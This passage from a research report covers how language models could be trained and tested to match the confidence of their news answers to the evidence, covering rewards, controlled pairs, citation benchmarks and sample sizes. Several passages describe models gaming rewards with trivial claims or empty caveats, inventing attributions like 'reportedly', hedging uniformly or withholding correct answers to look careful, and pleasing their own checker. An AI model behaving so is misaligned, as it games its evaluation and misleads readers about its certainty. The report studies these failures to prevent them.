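The Cardiff collection is much smaller than the set of 20,000 questions that Damani and colleagues used, and it covers only health research, mostly from British universities. A developer could extend it with an automatic exaggeration detector such as Wright and Augenstein's, but the model would also learn the detector's mistakes.

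Corrected stories are convenient training examples because the publisher has already marked the error, but many uncorrected stories also contain errors. By Maier's figures, nearly half of newspaper stories contain a factual error, yet newspapers correct only about 1% of all their stories. A model trained to treat every uncorrected story as accurate would put newspapers' accuracy at about 99%.

Claims such as early death tolls, election projections and announced launch dates avoid this problem because they eventually get a definite answer, whether or not anyone issues a correction. For example, the final death toll from a ferry accident provides a label for every early report of the toll, including the ones that were right.

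The third kind of data would teach a model which details should affect its confidence. Two versions of a story might be identical except that one attributes the battery's charging time to its maker and the other to an independent laboratory. The model's confidence should differ between these versions, but not between one copy of the maker's press release and three. Schuster and colleagues' training to reduce the effect of repetition shows that a model can learn part of this, at least for facts in tables.

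The reward could combine two of the tested methods. Damani and colleagues' formula works because the question is fixed in advance. If an assistant could choose which claims to make, the formula's Brier penalty would push it towards safe, trivial ones. Adding a reader model, as Band and colleagues did, could avoid this problem. The developer would write the questions beforehand ("How many people died?", "Did the researchers assign anyone to walk?"), have the reader model answer them from the assistant's text, and score those forecasts against the outcomes. An assistant that wrote "several people died" would score badly because the reader model couldn't forecast the death toll.

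### How the training could fail

A reward that penalises confident errors but not needless doubt would teach a model to hedge everything. The Brier score discourages this because it also penalises understated confidence, but it doesn't stop a model from adding useless caveats. "The situation may develop" doesn't change a reader's forecast, so a reward based on forecasts wouldn't penalise it. A developer would have to penalise length as well, and too large a penalty would remove useful caveats along with the useless ones.

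Models can also pick up hedges as a matter of style. In an example from Tao and colleagues' paper, a language model was asked for moderately confident sentences about a musician's age and wrote that the age was "reportedly 20", although it had seen no report. A model trained on such sentences learns "reportedly" as another word for "probably". News writing could teach a similar habit, because journalists often write "allegedly" for legal reasons, however strong the evidence is. One remedy is to reject any training answer that attributes a claim without a source to back it up.

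Trust in prestigious names is harder to prevent because it is partly justified. If well-known outlets are right more often in the training data, a model can get most of its reward by judging claims by the outlet's name and ignoring the evidence. It would then accept a claim that a respected newspaper copied from a bad press release and reject one from a local reporter who had been in the courtroom. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) addresses this kind of shortcut in models trained to check facts.

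Swapping the names of outlets between otherwise identical stories would expose a model's habit of judging claims by where they were published. To correct it, the training data should label individual claims instead of outlets, and include many cases in which a famous outlet was wrong or an obscure one was right. Removing names would go too far, because it matters whether a claim about a battery comes from its maker.

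Hindsight can distort training labels. Even a careful assistant will sometimes give a high probability to a report that turns out to be false. Scoring the assistant on that outcome is fair, but rewriting its answer to sound more doubtful is unfair if nobody had grounds for more doubt at the time. Pan and colleagues' method carries this risk because GPT-3.5 already had the right answer when it explained which documents to believe.

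The model's earlier training data may also include the outcome. A model trained on the final toll of a ferry accident can look well calibrated on the first day's reports without having evaluated them, so the events have to be more recent than the model's training data. Some outcomes also remain disputed, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that incomplete or disputed reference answers materially distort estimates of calibration.

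A developer can limit these problems by separating the writing of example answers from the scoring of forecasts. The writers would not know the outcome and would use only documents published before it. The developer would use the outcome later to score the model's forecasts, leaving out claims that remain in dispute.

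## Testing whether a model's hedging follows the evidence

A model that hedges often may simply have a cautious style. To find out whether its caution depends on the evidence, a tester has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. Anyone with access to a few models can run a small version of this test, but reliable results take more work.

### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is two sets of documents that differ in one respect, with the same questions about each. These examples are invented:

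| What differs | Version A | Version B | Confidence in B | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A peer-reviewed paper from a university measured a five-minute battery charge. | The battery maker's press release claims a five-minute charge. | Lower | The university in A, the maker in B |
| Copies | One agency story says 40 people died in a ferry accident. | Five sites carry the same story. | Unchanged | The agency in both |
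| Caveat | A press release says evening walkers slept longer. | The release adds that the researchers assigned nobody to walk. | Lower that walking lengthens sleep, unchanged that walkers slept longer | The university in both, with the caveat in B |
| Correction | An agency story says 40 people died. | The agency has since corrected the toll to 14. | Near zero for 40, high for 14 | The corrected story in B |

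In the copies pair, the model's hedging should not change for any claim. Each of the other pairs needs one claim for which the hedging should change and one for which it shouldn't. If the caveat makes a model doubt even that the walkers slept longer, the model has reacted to the caveat's cautious tone rather than its content. For the origin and correction pairs, the tester can add an unrelated document to both versions and ask about that too.

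The two versions in the origin pair differ both in peer review and in independence from the maker. A third version, in which the maker's own engineers publish a peer-reviewed paper, would separate the two effects.

Some pairs of prompts should get the same response, such as two that present the same documents in a different order. Models can favour an answer because of where it appears, so Schuster and colleagues presented every conflict in both orders. They also repeated their test with a "Can't be answered" option. Nothing in the tables could settle the conflict, yet most models gave that option little probability, though the figures ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B to 59% for Qwen2.5 32B.

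The test needs true claims as well as false ones, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected everything when Metales and colleagues added a note that the copies shared one source. Their false note, which said the copies were independent, didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance of false claims. The models that followed notes therefore mainly followed those that gave a reason for doubt.

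To score a pair, the tester can show each answer to a person or model that hasn't seen the documents and ask for an estimate of how likely each claim is. The pair passes if every estimate that should change moves in the right direction by at least a preset margin, say 10 percentage points, and every other estimate stays within that margin.

### Whether the source supports the statement

Attribution, the part researchers have worked on longest, needs its own score. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in which people judge whether a source fully supports a statement. AutoAIS replaces the human judges with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. AttrScore adds labels for citations that contradict the statement or give too little support for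 it.

The most widely used automatic benchmark is ALCE, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Its *citation recall* score measures whether the sources cited for a sentence together support it. Its *citation precision* score falls when a sentence cites sources it doesn't need. Suppose an assistant writes that 40 people died in the ferry accident and cites the coastguard's statement and a weather report. The sentence passes on recall, but the weather report lowers precision.

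A sentence often makes several claims, so newer measures split them up and check each one separately. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking only whether a source supports a sentence is a poor test of a citation, and also considers the user's question and the documents the model retrieved but didn't cite. For example, if an assistant cites one of the fourteen sites that copied the walking story, the page supports the sentence, but the agency's original or the university's paper would have been a better source.

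ALCE supplies the documents, but in *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked citations to live web pages. They gave 14 models research questions and tested whether each link opened, the page was on topic, and the page supported the claim cited to it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered that share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

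Those models have since been replaced. The method may also overstate the failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may be for only some of them.

A model can also raise some citation scores by citing more. To control for this, Guan included a version of the system that adds the second-best document to every citation, whether or not it helps. A real improvement has to beat that version. Guan also scored the citations with a different model from the ones that selected and checked them, so the system couldn't score well just by satisfying its own checker.

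All these measures would pass "walking improves sleep" with a link to the university's press release. The release does say so.

### Whether hedges and attributions survive

The next measure compares the wording of the answer with that of its source. Belem and colleagues count how often a rewrite changes the stated certainty, with separate counts for increases and decreases. In news-style rewriting, telling models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of sentences with such changes from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so an average shift would have been near zero even though two in five sentences still misstated the source's certainty.

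By the same measure, published news sentences by human writers differed in certainty from the scientific findings in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models. This comparison is rough and uncontrolled, since the human writers may have had other information and other aims.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, measures the share of uncertain statements that keep their level of uncertainty, the share that become more certain, and the share that become more hedged than the source. These measures would carry over well to news. A tester can also list every claim the source attributes to a named party and check whether the answer still names that party. An answer that keeps "may" but drops "the White House says" would fail this check.

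### Whether wording matches the model's own confidence

*Faithful calibration* is the match between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is. The usual score, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024):

1. Estimate the model's confidence in a claim from repeated answers to the same question, much as Liu and Cohan did.
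2. Rate how decisive the wording of the claim is, from 0 to 1.
3. Score the claim as 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.
4. Average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally.

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The models in the 2024 study scored close to that without special instructions, and prompting raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found scores near or below 0.5, and asking models to express uncertainty raised them by up to 0.2.

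The score can reward uninformative hedging, although these results don't show it. A model that worded every claim as 50% likely would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than either of those prompted models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the general point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that uniform hedging gives users no signal. Testers should therefore also report how strongly decisiveness and confidence are correlated.

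Faithful calibration can't replace the controlled pairs either. Reading five copies of a false story may make a model confident in it, and confident wording would then count as faithful.

### The cost of too much and too little confidence

For claims that somebody later settles, the Brier score measures what the model's confidence was worth. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, a model that states 60% has an expected score of 0.24, where lower is better. A model that states 98%, perhaps because it counted three copies as three reports, has an expected score of

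0.6 × (0.98 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.98² ≈ 0.38

Needless hedging has a cost too, such as the 0.06 it adds when readers take a 95% chance for 70%.

Calibration error alone is not enough to test whether a model's hedging follows the evidence, because a model that states the same average probability for every claim can be perfectly calibrated. A simple additional check is to subtract the share of well-supported claims that the model hedges from the share of weakly supported claims that it hedges. A model that hedges every claim or none scores zero.

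Refusing to answer can also make a model look careful. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The test should count both the errors a model avoids and the correct answers it withholds.

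### How many answers a test needs

Suppose one model fails 20% of the time and another fails 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a tester needs about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

answers from each model. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed. If 20% of the questions are ones that one model fails and the other passes, about 155 questions are enough, because the questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. The same reasoning applies to one model's answers to controlled pairs. Metales and colleagues used only 80 false claims about invented people in each condition, but when Llama 3.2 saw three copies of a report instead of one, it switched from rejecting to accepting 52 claims and never switched the other way. Gemini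 2.5 Pro switched one way on 22 claims and the other way on 12, which could be chance.

Asking many questions about one story, by contrast, raises the number of answers needed, because a model that misreads the story will get several of them wrong. With five questions per story and a correlation of 0.2 between the failures, the test needs about 520 answers instead of 290, from roughly 105 stories.

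The Brier score also requires enough settled claims. About 50 would usually be enough to show that a model is overconfident if it states 98% when it should state 60%, but showing this would take about 750 if the model states 70%.

### Who judges the answers

Journalists are well suited to judge attribution and tone. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* gives them categories for faults, including unsupported sources, opinion not marked as opinion, misattributed agency copy and over-confident tone. The categories overlap, so two journalists can spot the same fault and categorize it differently. There seems to be no published figure for how often they agree, and failure rates in the broadcasters' study varied widely between newsrooms. A tester should have two journalists grade some of the same answers, then measure separately how often they agree that there is a fault and how often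 they agree on its category.

Ordinary readers are the right judges of how confident an answer sounds, but many are needed because average ratings are steadier than individual ones. People in Belem and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.85 between language models' ratings of how confident sentences sound and human ratings, so a model can reasonably stand in for the average reader when judging common hedges.

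Expertise also changes judgements of support. In a small study by B and colleagues, cybersecurity experts were more likely than general analysts to judge that a source fully supported a summary sentence. The experts may have recognised paraphrases that the analysts missed, or filled gaps from their own knowledge.

Language models are cheap enough to use for judging every answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of whether passages supported sentences with those of human judges. The judgements matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when people edited GPT-4o's judgements, though seeing those judgements first may have swayed them. Most disagreements involved partial support. When another person and a different model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge, so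 a mismatch doesn't always mean GPT-4o was wrong.

Judges shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling an argument as written by a person or an AI affected people's judgements more than models' judgements.

Judging errors also increase the number of answers needed. If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, true failure rates of 20% and 30% are measured as 26% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so detecting it takes about 510 answers per model instead of 290. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) criticises existing citation tests for assuming that the checker is reliable. A tester could estimate both error rates by grading a few hundred answers by hand.

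### Ground truth, leakage and changing systems

A tester can check whether an answer matches its source by reading both. It may take months to learn whether the claim is true, and claims that do get settled, such as death tolls, are probably easier than the rest. It is even harder to determine how confident the answer should have been on the day, since no later event reveals this. Controlled pairs avoid part of this problem because the tester only needs to know whether confidence should rise or fall between the two versions.

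A model may also already know the outcome from its training data or from a live search that finds a later article. Testers can prevent this by inventing the claims, and can check whether that worked by asking each question without any documents. When asked this way, the models tested by Metales and colleagues accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people.

Testing with invented claims makes models look more gullible than they would be on familiar subjects. After three copies, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims about invented people and only 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts. A good test would therefore include some real stories published after the models' training data ends.

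Commercial assistants and the pages they search can change from week to week. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) follows earlier benchmarks in using a frozen collection of documents and a fixed search tool, which keeps scores comparable. But a frozen test can't show what users get today, so testers also need live rounds. Running every assistant in the same few days, and repeating some questions unchanged in each round, would help show whether a higher score comes from a better assistant or an easier week of news.

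### What existing benchmarks cover

| Test | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Whether supplied documents support the sentences that cite them | Whether those documents are reliable or independent |
| Onweller and colleagues | The same for live web pages, and whether links work | Hedges, and the quality of the source |
| Belem and colleagues | Whether stated certainty survives rewriting | Whether the original certainty was justified |
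| cMFG | Whether wording matches the model's own confidence | Whether that confidence is justified |
| Schuster and colleagues | Effects of source type and repetition on a choice between answers | Free text and real news |
| Metales and colleagues | Effects of copies and notes about shared sources | How the model words its answer |
| The broadcasters' study | Sourcing, attribution and tone in real news answers | Controlled changes, and confidence scored against outcomes |

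*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) similarly criticizes research on uncertainty for mostly testing hedging, stated confidence or refusals in isolation. Few tests have become common standards. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 12 studies had used all of ALCE and that researchers had reused only one other evaluation framework.

No published benchmark seems to change the sourcing of a news story, or add a later correction, and then check whether the assistant's wording changes to match. The quickest way to create one would be to take the pairs that Metales and colleagues built, have models write a short answer instead of "True" or "False", and compare the certainty of the two answers using Belem and colleagues' method. Belem and colleagues validated that method only for a text and its rewrite, so the tester would first have to check it against human readers'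 judgments of pairs of news answers.
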